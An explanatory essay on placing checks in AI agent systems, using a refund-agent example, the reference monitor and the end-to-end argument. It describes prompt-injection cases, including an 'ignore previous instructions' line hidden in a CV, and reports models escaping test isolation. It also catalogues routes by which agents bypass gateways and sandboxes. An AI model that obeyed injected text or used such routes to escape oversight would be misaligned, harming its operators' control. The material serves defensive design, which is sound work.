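# Where to place correctness and safety checks in layered AI agent systems

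## The layers of an AI agent and the end-to-end argument

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model can act only through several layers of ordinary software, usually a program that runs the model, shared infrastructure that carries requests, and the services that move money or change records. Any of these layers can hold a check, meaning code that compares an action or its outcome with a requirement and flags any mismatch. Designers therefore have to choose where to put each check. A rule such as "no refund above $200" could go in the model's instructions, the program around the model, the infrastructure or the payment service, and its usefulness depends greatly on the choice.

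Two older bodies of work bear on where to place checks. In the 1970s, security engineers worked out what makes a check impossible to bypass, and their answer tends to favor putting checks in shared lower layers that every request must pass through. In the early 1980s, network designers asked which part of a system can verify that a job was done correctly, and they concluded that checks belong closer to the application.

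### One refund, from message to database

For example, an online kitchenware shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The kettle's list price is $50, but she bought it on sale for $40, so the shop owes her $40. The same order included a $55 toaster, so the shop had charged her card a total of $95.

Her message goes first to the *harness*, the program around the model that builds its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides this layer into eight parts: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, and a runtime that handles tasks such as retries and timeouts. For the refund, the harness combines the shop's instructions, the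 customer's message and a description of each tool the model may use into one long text, which it passes to the model.

The harness changes what the same model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI found that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. That figure comes from one evaluation and should not be applied to refunds.

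The model answers with a *tool call*, a structured request to run an outside function, which gives the function's name and arguments. Here the name might be "refund_payment" and the arguments order 4417 and an amount of $40. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, gives such calls a fixed format, with the method "tools/call" followed by the tool's name and arguments. Writing the call does not move any money, because the harness still has to pick it up and send it on.

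Two parts of the harness can stop it there. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Permission rules decide which of the remaining actions go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which the shop forbids. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because each can fail while the other works. A program inside an intact sandbox can still delete the files it was supposed to work on, and no approval rule will contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. The shop might use the sandbox to block every network address except one, and the permission rules to send refunds above $200 to a clerk. Neither control checks whether $40 is the right amount.

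The one open address belongs to a *gateway*, which receives tool calls over a network and forwards, changes or refuses them. A gateway is a kind of *middleware*, software that sits between the agent and the services it uses and that many applications share. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on the Kubernetes container platform, treats this boundary as the most important point of control. Its gateway sends a structured query to a separate policy engine, listing the agent, user, tool, arguments and some facts about the session. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's approved description, strips suspicious markup from the tools' replies, logs each call with the decision on it, and limits the rate of calls.

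A gateway's operator decides how much of each call it examines. Before MCP's July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained that a gateway would be able to route traffic by a header, whereas earlier deployments had needed deep packet inspection. This makes the servers easier to run, but a gateway that reads only the header handles a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund identically. An operator who wants to limit refund amounts must still have the gateway read the body.

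The gateway passes the call to the payment service, which looks up the card payment for order 4417, confirms that the $40 refund is no more than the $95 charged, sends the money back to the card and writes a row to its *database* with the payment, the amount and the time. A reply then travels back up through the layers. In MCP, it includes an "isError" field, set here to false. The model receives the reply and generates a message telling the customer that her refund is on its way.

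An *endpoint* is the place that holds the facts that determine whether a requirement is met, usually the service that acts or the application that set the task. The refund has two endpoints: the payment database, which records what each card received, and the shop's order records, which show who bought the kettle and at what price. *Application knowledge* means facts of this kind, about the task, the user, the business rules and the current records. Shared infrastructure does not normally hold these facts. For example, a vendor's gateway does not come with the kettle's sale price.

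An ordinary web shop has most of these layers too, but an agent changes who decides which action to take. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may now be four separate parties. A valid credential on the refund call therefore identifies the agent but doesn't establish whether anyone with authority over the refund wanted it.

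### Prompt injection

Sometimes an agent does harm because it innocently misreads a request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that takes a request to "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion and issues a well-formed delete command with a wildcard. Other times, someone deliberately causes the misreading through *prompt injection*, which is text in material the agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions.

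*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The refund agent has the same weakness whenever it reads text the shop did not write. A customer could attach a receipt with a line of white text saying that policy now allows full refunds on every order in the account. The services the agent consults are also suspect. Surapani and colleagues note that a mailbox is both something the agent needs permission to open and a source of text from strangers.

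SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never runs the data. David C argues that this fix does not carry over to prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from a single run of text, with no separation between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer real instructions helps, and so does marking outside text as such. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority for them. The usual kind can be repaired, but David C expects this kind to stay confusable, and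 so advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

This has already happened outside the laboratory. Gertler and colleagues describe a vulnerability in a coding agent with access to a Supabase database. Text from users went through the same workflow as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority.

The shop's instruction to the agent, "never refund more than $200," is only advice. It is worth writing and may well work nearly all the time, but it is in the same stream of text as the attacker's sentence, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

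### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

A real limit needs an *enforcement point*, a place where software can inspect an action and stop it before it takes effect. It also needs *complete mediation*, which means that every action must pass through an enforcement point. Both ideas are much older than language models.

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted staff with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those users would be able to write and run programs of their own, and any of them might turn out to be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, the things they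 might touch along the top, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as read or write. Anderson set three demands on the mechanism that does the comparing:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs have become part of the security machinery, and they must meet the other two demands themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check has no need to get past it.
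- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases, and no basis for certifying the system.

The report checked a commercial machine of the day against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. GCOS III could not itself serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

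In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* named the design principle of complete mediation and set out what it requires. The check must cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in between. For example, if a clerk withdraws an agent's access to an account at 10:05, a permission cached at 10:00 is wrong. The paper also explains why protection mechanisms in particular should be small and simple. Normal users do not try improper access paths, so they will not notice a mistake that opens one. Control AC-25 in the US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-25 Reference Monitor*,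 still requires the same three properties in nearly the same words.

A language model makes a poor reference monitor for its own actions, because prompt injection can tamper with it using only text and nobody can test a large model completely. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks when it is both the enforcer and the party under constraint. The tool call is a far better place to check its actions. Surapani and colleagues center their review on the tool call and argue that a system should decide whether to allow each call as it comes, rather than rely on a broad credential issued when the agent starts. A gateway can do this for the shop, as long as the refund agent has no other route to the payment service. The agent could bypass the gateway if it had an open network connection and its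 scripts could read a file containing a payment key.

Complete mediation is valuable because it ensures that the gateway checks every refund, but it does not supply the facts the check needs. The grid behind the gateway can record that this agent may issue refunds up to $200, but it has no place to record the price the customer paid for her kettle.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark examined which layer has those facts in computer networks. Designers of the time kept adding services such as guaranteed delivery to the network itself, and the three doubted that applications gained as much as the designers supposed. They argued that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of the connection. On its own, the network can provide at best an incomplete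 version of such a function, which may still be useful for speed.

Their main example is a program that must move a file from computer A to computer B without damage. It takes five steps:

1. On A, the transfer program has the file system read the file from disk and hand it over in blocks.
2. The program asks the communication system to send the data, which that system splits into packets.
3. The network carries the packets from A to B.
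4. On B, communication software takes the data out of the packets and gives it to the part of the transfer program that runs there.
5. That part asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

Saltzer and colleagues then list five things that a careful designer might worry about:

1. The disk on A may return wrong data, perhaps because of a hardware fault, even though the file was correct when first written.
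2. The file system, the transfer program or the communication software may make a mistake while copying the data, on either machine.
3. A processor or its memory may suffer a passing error during the copying.
4. The network may lose a packet, change some of its bits or deliver it twice.
5. Either machine may crash partway through, with an unknown amount of the work done.

One response is to strengthen every step with duplicate copies, timeouts and retries. This is a lot of extra work when the faults are rare. It also doesn't solve the problem of the copying mistakes, because the only defence against those is to write correct programs, and the author of the transfer program did not write all the programs involved.

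The alternative is to check once, at the end. The file is stored with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents but long enough that a damaged file has only a negligible chance of producing the same one. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If it matches the original checksum, the transfer counts as complete. Otherwise, the program starts again. The program reads from the disk because a checksum of data still in B's memory would miss an error in the final write. The check works without identifying which of the five things went wrong. A bad disk on A, a copying bug and a lost packet all produce a mismatch, while a crash leaves A without a matching checksum, so the transfer never counts as complete.

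Suppose the network's builders guarantee perfect transmission. This removes the fourth problem on the list but leaves the other four, so the transfer program still needs its final checksum and retry. With those in place, the result is correct whether or not the network is especially reliable, and the guarantee only reduces the number of retries.

### A byte pair in a million

Saltzer and colleagues describe an example of this at MIT, where gateways (here meaning computers that pass packets from one network to the next) joined several local networks. The system verified a checksum on every packet at each hop between gateways. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable. But the checksum protected data only during transmission, not while each gateway copied it from an input buffer to an output buffer.

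One gateway developed a fault in that copying step and swapped a pair of neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. Both checksums still matched, because the incoming one was checked before the damage and the outgoing one was computed after it. At that error rate, a 50,000-byte file would come through unharmed about nineteen times in twenty, so a casual test would probably have found nothing. Programmers repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through the gateway, and some of the files were corrupted. Their owners ended up comparing them by hand with old printed listings.

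The per-hop check was a sound way to detect whether bits had changed on the wire, but the programmers had relied on it for a different purpose.

### Delivery receipts

Similarly, delivering a message does not guarantee that the recipient will act on it. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. This helped control congestion inside the network, but Saltzer and colleagues report that it was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the target application had acted on the message. Only the target application can report whether it did, by replying, in their words, "I did it" or "I didn't".

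A destination computer could guarantee that the application acts on every message the computer accepts. This is enough for some purposes, but it fails when the application might reject the request or when one action should go ahead only if others elsewhere succeed. The paper also extends the reasoning to encryption and to suppressing duplicate messages.

### What checks in the lower layers are good for

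Saltzer and colleagues argue that the lower layers should still do some of the work of making a system reliable. They give the example of a network that loses one packet in a hundred. If a program sends a whole file and checks it only at the end, the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.99 to the power of the number of packets. That is about 37% for 100 packets and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 packets, so the method is correct but useless in practice for large files. Catching and resending lost packets early, at a lower layer, greatly improves the odds. This need not work perfectly, because the final checksum is still there.

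So the reliability of the lower layers is a performance trade-off. Work in a shared layer adds overhead for every application that uses the layer, including those that don't need the work, and the layer may have too little information to do it efficiently. But a network that resends a packet at the hop where it was lost recovers sooner than an application that must request it from the far end. The end-to-end argument does not settle where these early checks belong. The network could do them, or the receiving program could send back a checksum on each portion of the file as it arrives. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" says only that choosing intelligently takes a great deal of information about how the system works.

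Applying the argument also requires identifying the ends correctly, which is harder than it sounds. In a live telephone call, the network should not hold up speech to resend damaged packets, because the delay disrupts the conversation and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. If the same speech is recorded as a message for later, the network should resend them, because delay matters much less and the listener will have nobody to ask.

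Tran and colleagues use the 1984 paper to argue for controls *in the network*. They reason that the relevant endpoint for preventing an agent from leaking data is the agent itself, which cannot do the job because an attacker can manipulate it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a shared layer of reputation and screening for networks of agents, and cites the same paper to explain that layer's limits. The layer cannot ensure that a particular answer is correct, because only the application and its human owners have the ground truth.

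These two positions are compatible because one concerns confining an agent and the other concerns judging its work. Tran and colleagues concede that fixed connection rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. Their use of "endpoint" needs care, though. They call the agent an endpoint because it sits at the end of a network connection, but the agent in the shop doesn't hold the order or payment records, only the copies it received as text.

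### A valid call and a wrong refund

Suppose the model writes 4471 instead of 4417 when it copies the order number from the customer's message. Order 4471 belongs to a different customer, who paid $120 for it last week. The harness receives a well-formed call. The gateway confirms that this agent may issue refunds and that $40 is under the limit. The payment service finds a payment of $120 with nothing yet refunded, returns $40 to that customer's card and writes the row. The result comes back with "isError" set to false, and the agent tells the woman with the cracked kettle that her money is on its way.

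Every message arrived intact. The reply confirmed more than delivery, because it came from the service that acted and accurately reported a $40 refund on order 4471. But it confirmed only that the call had been carried out. The customer had asked for something else, and no layer compared the call with the request.

The amount can also be wrong without causing an error. If the model gets the order number right but takes the kettle's list price from the product page, it requests a refund of $50. That is less than the $95 payment, so the refund goes through and the right customer receives $10 too much.

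Saltzer and colleagues give banks as one example, because their high-level audits uncover withdrawals from the wrong account as well as faults in the underlying data systems. A similar audit at the shop would start from the row in the payment database, trace it to the card and the order, and compare both with the complaining customer's order records, which show order 4417 for one kettle at $40.

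## Deciding which layer can settle a requirement

The shop's limit on refund amounts could not have saved the $40 that went to the owner of order 4471, because the amount was within the limit. Repeating the limit in every layer would not have helped either. A designer has to start from one requirement and find a layer that can settle it, and four questions do most of the work:

1. Which facts decide the requirement?
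2. Which layer has those facts while it can still stop the action?
3. Can the party under constraint alter that layer or avoid it?
4. Must the system prevent a failure, or is it enough to detect the failure and undo it?

Small differences in wording can change which layer can settle a requirement. "No refund above $200" depends on one number in the tool call and another in the shop's policy, so a gateway that reads the call can settle it. "No refund above what the customer paid" depends on a payment record, which a gateway does not normally have. "Refunds must be safe" mixes several requirements, and the designer has to separate them before assigning any of them to a layer.

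Often no single layer has all the facts before the action happens. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an enforcement point close to the model has more of the task's context but less power to enforce, while one close to the resource has a firmer boundary but less information about the action's purpose. The designer can pass the missing facts to the layer that can stop the action, or divide the requirement between layers. If neither is possible, the check has to come after the action.

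An agent can bypass a layer by finding another route, which complete mediation prevents. It can also go through the layer but give it false information. If a gateway relies on the agent to report that a clerk approved a refund, anyone who controls the agent can pass the check without that approval.

### When undoing a mistake is enough

The file transfer could rely on a check at the end because a bad copy hurts nobody and the program can send the file again. Mistakes in many of an agent's actions are harder to correct. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by their effect on the outside world. Some change nothing, some have an inverse that restores the earlier state, and some have no remedy or only an impractical one.

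Undoing an action requires both an inverse and someone able to carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state. The party that acted must be able to write that state back without help. Outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it. An audit log can meet the first condition while the other two remain unmet.

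Waghmare and Sufi also drafted ratings for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, on a scale from R0, which includes read-only calls, to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. These ratings are rough. When one of the two reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The counts cover the tools that servers offer, which may differ a lot from the tools that agents call.

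Undoing an action can itself cause damage. In one database experiment, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted that person's row. So before a designer settles for detection, it is worth writing down who would notice the failure, how soon, and what they could still fix.

### Checks that serve an application and checks that restrain it

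A passage on encryption in the 1984 end-to-end paper bears on whether the constrained party can avoid a check. Saltzer and colleagues first consider encryption as a service to applications, and give three reasons why the network need not provide it. The application would have to trust the network with the keys, the data would be readable between entering the destination computer and reaching the right program, and the application would still have to check that the message was authentic. An application that encrypts its own messages deals with all three problems.

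Saltzer and colleagues then consider a system owner who wants to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information that should stay inside. Encryption by the application doesn't help, since the application may be the program sending the information out. The network can instead encrypt everything that enters it, and one key for all the computers is enough because the traffic only has to be unreadable outside the system. They call the two uses of encryption complementary and conclude that "neither mechanism can satisfy both requirements completely."

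Some checks help an application do its own job correctly, such as a checksum on a transferred file. The application has no reason to evade these checks, so they belong in whichever layer has the information needed to perform them. Other checks restrain an application on behalf of someone else, and they have to sit where the application cannot interfere with them. An agent needs both kinds. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds wants help getting them right, and it also wants to make sure the agent cannot email the customer list to a stranger. It is hard to sort agents into cooperative and hostile ones, because a cooperative agent can become hostile when it opens an attachment containing a prompt injection.

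Later writers on the end-to-end argument emphasized this distinction. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors gives the example of military systems that use ordinary commercial computers but need assurance that those computers won't leak secrets. A common solution is to encrypt on the communication link, so that nobody has to prove the computers trustworthy. Moors concludes that placement depends on who is responsible for a function and how far they can trust others to perform it.

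Clark and Blumenthal (2011), in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, point out that the 1984 paper, which Clark co-wrote, tacitly assumed that the computers at the ends were trustworthy. They propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs at a point where the application can be trusted to do its job. For example, a virus checker may work better on a mail server than on the recipient's computer, because a virus could attack that computer before its own checker noticed. This proposal also raises the question "trusted by whom?", and they observe that one party's end is sometimes another party's middle. The customer and the shop both have a stake in the refund, and a check that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

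### The case for enforcement in the network

Tran and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents. They conclude that the network is the natural place for privacy and security controls because an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks. A central control outside the agent can observe every outgoing flow and, they claim, "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere."

The proposed design gives each agent a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts the agent's messages and requests. A central service called the control plane, which the agent cannot reach, sets the rules and distributes them to the sidecars. An agent starts with no permission to send data anywhere, then receives narrow, revocable permissions that specify the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. The sidecar settles clear-cut requests with fixed rules and passes the rest to a "semantic engine", which considers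 the task, the user's intent and the agent's recent activity before it allows, changes or refuses the request, or asks a person.

The argument for using a sidecar to restrain an agent is strong, because a sidecar that controls the only way out still works after an attacker's text has taken over the agent. But the claim that nothing remains to be done elsewhere contradicts the paper's concession that fixed rules miss oversharing with an approved recipient.

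Suppose the shop arranges for a courier to collect the cracked kettle. The courier's server is on the approved list, and the courier needs the customer's name and address but not her order history. A rule that checks only destinations would allow both a message with her address and a message with her whole order history.

For such cases, Tran and colleagues propose a function that checks the sender, recipient, task and labels of each flow. A network can usually identify the sender and recipient, but the task has to come from the application that set it, and the labels have to come from a program that recorded what the data was when the agent read it. The network therefore enforces a decision that depends on facts supplied by other layers. In their limitations section, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who manipulates the context supplied by the agent may get the semantic engine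 to approve a bad request. The design also covers only outgoing data, and its control ends at the organisation's boundary. They present it as a reference design and report no tests.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the network a smaller role. In that design the network has no access to the agent's plan or session state, so it only enforces another component's decision about whether an action is proper. That seems right for the courier, but for a plain list of permitted hosts the network can both decide and enforce.

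### Linking the user's intent to the executed action

If other layers have to supply the facts, it would help to have a statement of what they are jointly supposed to achieve. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to provide one. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine instructions do what the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for a realistic compiler of the C language. An agent likewise translates a request into a plan, then into tool calls, and finally into operations on a computer. Qu and colleagues want its execution to be faithful to the user's intent throughout, and they break this down into four properties:

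- *Instruction integrity*: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and never to text that an attacker planted.
- *Data flow integrity*: data moves from one tool to another only where its origin permits.
- *Judgment integrity*: irrelevant material in what the agent reads does not alter its decisions.
- *Tool integrity*: each tool does what it declares and nothing more.

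They express judgment integrity as an equation. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let *δ* be added material that does not change the right answer. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such *δ*,

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means inserting the material into the data. If a customer's letter about a cracked kettle also says that experts consider her the shop's most honest customer, the refund should be the same as without that sentence.

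They argue that the four properties suffice because they protect each of the agent's possible steps: reasoning, putting together an action and executing it. Judgment integrity prevents an attacker from corrupting the agent's reasoning. Instruction integrity and data flow integrity prevent an attacker from making the agent choose the wrong action or fill in the wrong data. Tool integrity prevents an attacker from corrupting the tool that executes the action.

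Qu and colleagues compared eleven existing defences with this list and found that none covers all of it. CaMeL, a design that derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, received full marks for instruction integrity and data flow integrity and none for the other two. They explain that judgment is much harder to protect because a designer can keep untrusted text away from the choice of tool, but not away from an agent whose task is to review that text.

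This view explains how a system can fail even when each of its layers works. Even if a sandbox confines a tool perfectly, the agent can still call that tool for a bad reason. Data flow integrity also lets the shop describe what is wrong with sending the courier an order history, which a list of hosts does not.

Qu and colleagues define a failure as a departure from the user's intent *due to attacks*, which excludes the error of the agent that wrote 4471 for 4417, because nobody attacked it. The refund traced back to a genuine request, no data went anywhere prohibited for data of its origin, and the payment tool behaved as declared. The equation compares the agent's decision with and without irrelevant text, so an agent that miscopies the number both times passes. All four properties can therefore hold even when $40 goes to a stranger. The comparison to a correct compiler overstates what these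 properties guarantee, since a correct compiler doesn't make innocent mistakes either.

They also take for granted whose intent counts. A customer who claims a refund for a kettle she never bought has a clear intent, but an agent that carried it out faithfully would be helping her cheat the shop. The shop's rules have to be separate requirements, with their own facts and places for a check.

### Facts that become available at different times

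Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, are more concerned with when a check is possible. They imagine a care robot whose instructions are to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Three kinds of safety claim apply to it:

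- The plan fits the caregiver's intent and the rules of the home. A program can check this from the request, the policies and the caregiver's role, before the robot has observed anything.
- Present conditions allow the plan. This needs sensor data, which might show that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure.
- The robot moves safely. The facts about this come into being only as it moves, for instance when a resident steps into the corridor.

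They argue that no single stage can certify all three requirements. Room 15 could be open or closed when the robot carries out the same plan, so a check of the plan alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Likewise, two runs with the same plan and the same starting conditions may differ in whether the robot later hits someone. An architecture with fewer than three stages must therefore either leave something unchecked or perform the checks at three different times inside one component.

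The stages form a chain of *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which each stage promises a property that the next one relies on. If *p*<sub>U</sub> is the probability that the user stage keeps its promise, *p*<sub>O|U</sub> the probability that the operational stage does so given that the user stage has, and *p*<sub>F|OU</sub> the same for movement given both, then

P(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>.

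With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. If failing sensors reduce the middle figure to 0.783, the product drops to about 71%, and even perfect performance in the other two stages could raise it only to 78.3%. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for a real agent, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge, partly because each step depends on earlier ones and partly because several stages may rely on the same language model and fail together. One of the paper's other formulas, which adds in the chance that pairs of stages fail together, appears as a lower bound on safety but is an upper bound. With the paper's own figures, it gives 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826.

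The point about timing also applies outside robotics. Suppose two requests arrive together, each for a $60 refund on the $95 order. If a gateway looks up the order before either refund has gone through, both requests will pass its check. Only the service that writes the refunds can check the second request against the $35 left after the first.

For the refund, it makes more sense to require the check on intent to finish before the first action with consequences than before the agent observes the world. Bensalem and colleagues require the earlier check because physical actions are generally irreversible. That requirement is too broad, because looking up an order is also an observation and changes nothing. The shop needs to look up the order to find out whether $40 is the right amount.

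The number of stages may also differ from the robot's three. A refund has no continuous movement to supervise, but it does have a later stage that the robot's architecture leaves out, when someone finds out whether the task succeeded. Bensalem and colleagues say their framework covers safety and not performance, so a layer that blocked every action could pass. A stage is a moment in time and doesn't require a separate machine, so one component could run all three checks in turn. They object that outsiders would find this harder to audit, which is a fair reason to separate the checks but doesn't make combining them impossible.

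### Four requirements for a refund

The answers for the shop differ a great deal from one requirement to the next.

| Requirement | Facts that decide it | Where to check | What to keep out of the agent's control | Prevent or repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with unknown hosts | The destination and the list of approved hosts | Sandbox or network boundary, before a connection opens | The list, and any other way out | Prevent |
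| No refund above the order value | The original charge and earlier refunds | Payment service, as it makes the refund | Other tools that can pay out money | Prevent |
| Payment to the right customer | Who is complaining and who placed the order | The shop's refund service, before it calls the payment service | The customer's identity | Prevent, with an audit for misses |
| The customer's problem solved | What she wanted, what the records show and what she says afterwards | The shop's application, after the refund | The status of the case | Detect and repair |

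**No contact with unknown hosts.** Shared infrastructure can settle this requirement without knowing anything about the agent's task, because the connection attempt contains the destination. The check must block the connection before it is made, since a message to an unknown host may disclose information and restoring a backup can't undo that. The check does not cover sending too much information to the courier, which is a separate requirement and depends on different facts.

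**No refund above the order value.** The customer paid for order 4417 with a single card charge, so the payment service can enforce this limit. The payment company Stripe, for example, returns an error when a shop tries to refund more than is left on a charge, according to its *Create a refund*. A shop can make several partial refunds, but Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* specifies that their total cannot exceed the original charge. The second of the two $60 refunds would therefore fail. The agent cannot change the charge, but it could get around the limit if the shop also gave it a tool for issuing gift cards. This check would still let through the $50 refund for a $40 kettle. Catching that mistake requires comparing the refund with the price of the returned item, which only the shop's order records contain.

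**Payment to the right customer.** Stripe sends a refund back to the payment method the customer originally used, so an attacker cannot supply a new card number. But in the case of order 4471, the same rule sends the money to the wrong person. The shop has to check that the complaining customer placed the order, and its refund service can do this before any money moves. The service should take the complaining customer's identity from her login. If the model fills it in, the model can get it wrong in the same way as the order number, or an attacker can choose it. Gifts need another rule, since the person with the broken kettle may not be the one who bought it.

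Relying on repair would be risky here. The shop has a complete record of the mistaken refund, but it probably cannot take the money back without the stranger's agreement. The stranger may already know about the refund, because Stripe can email customers when one goes through. Of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions, only the one about records clearly holds. An audit is still useful for catching cases that other checks miss, but it should not be the main defence.

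No layer can determine before the refund whether the customer's problem is solved, because some of the facts do not exist yet. She may still be dissatisfied after the right amount goes to the right card, perhaps because she had asked for a replacement and the agent overlooked it. Afterwards, the shop can compare her request with the order and payment records, and it can ask her. It should not accept the agent's own message that the case is closed, since it is checking the agent's work. If something is wrong, the shop can reopen the case and send a new kettle. Finding out late is acceptable because the checks on the amount and the recipient have already limited the possible loss.

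## Finding every path by which the agent can act

The shop's refund service can check a refund against the order records only if the refund goes through that service. A script that can read the payment key could bypass it. Complete mediation requires the designer to find every such route and either add a check to it or close it.

You can't find these gaps by reading a check's own log, because the log contains only the actions that reached the check. For example, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental tool that intercepts a coding agent's tool calls and allows them, refuses them or asks the user. If the agent writes a C program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives the commands "gcc main.c -o main" and "./main". It receives no information about what the program then does, which might include deleting files or opening a connection.

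A product's name can also make its coverage seem broader than it is. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, restricts the agent's shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, and local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access. So adding a folder to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths does not stop the file-reading tool from opening files in that folder.

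### Fifteen paths

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tried to list every route from a model's decision to an effect. They started from the routes that real harnesses use, had two language models propose and criticise candidate lists, and settled on 15. They also sorted the places where vendors put checks into eight designs:

- no enforcement
- a gateway in front of remote tool servers
- the same gateway, with a network rule that blocks other outgoing connections
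- that arrangement, with local tool servers also sending their traffic through the gateway
- the harness's own permission rules
- those permission rules plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- a control in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which programs must call to open a file, start another program or use the network

They then worked out which paths each design would check. The table gives their answers for four of the designs, with added examples. "Blocks" means something outside the policy, such as a firewall, stops the action without evaluating it. "Depends" means the answer varies with how a team has connected the parts.

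| Path | Example | Plain gateway | Gateway, other exits blocked, local servers included | Harness permissions | Kernel position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool inside the harness, no outside effect | A function adds up prices in memory | Misses | Misses | Checks | Misses |
| 2. Direct file or network operation by the harness | A built-in tool saves a file | Misses | Misses | Misses | Checks |
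| 3. Child process | A shell command finishes before the tool call returns | Misses | Misses | Checks | Checks |
| 4. Direct network connection | A script contacts the payment provider | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Checks |
| 5. Helper on the same machine | A script asks a local program to forward a message | Misses | Misses | Misses | Checks |
| 6. Remote tool server | The harness sends the refund call over HTTP | Checks | Checks | Checks | Checks |
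| 7. Local tool server, over pipes | The harness starts a file-search server | Misses | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| 8. Local tool server, over another local channel | The same server listens on a local socket | Misses | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| 9. Tool call made inside a tool | A reporting function contacts a tool server | Depends | Depends | Misses | Checks |
| 10. Sub-agent | The agent hands the courier booking to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checks |
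| 11. Scheduled job | The agent adds a task that runs at midnight | Misses | Misses | Misses | Depends |
| 12. Background process | A script keeps running after the tool call returns | Misses | Misses | Misses | Checks |
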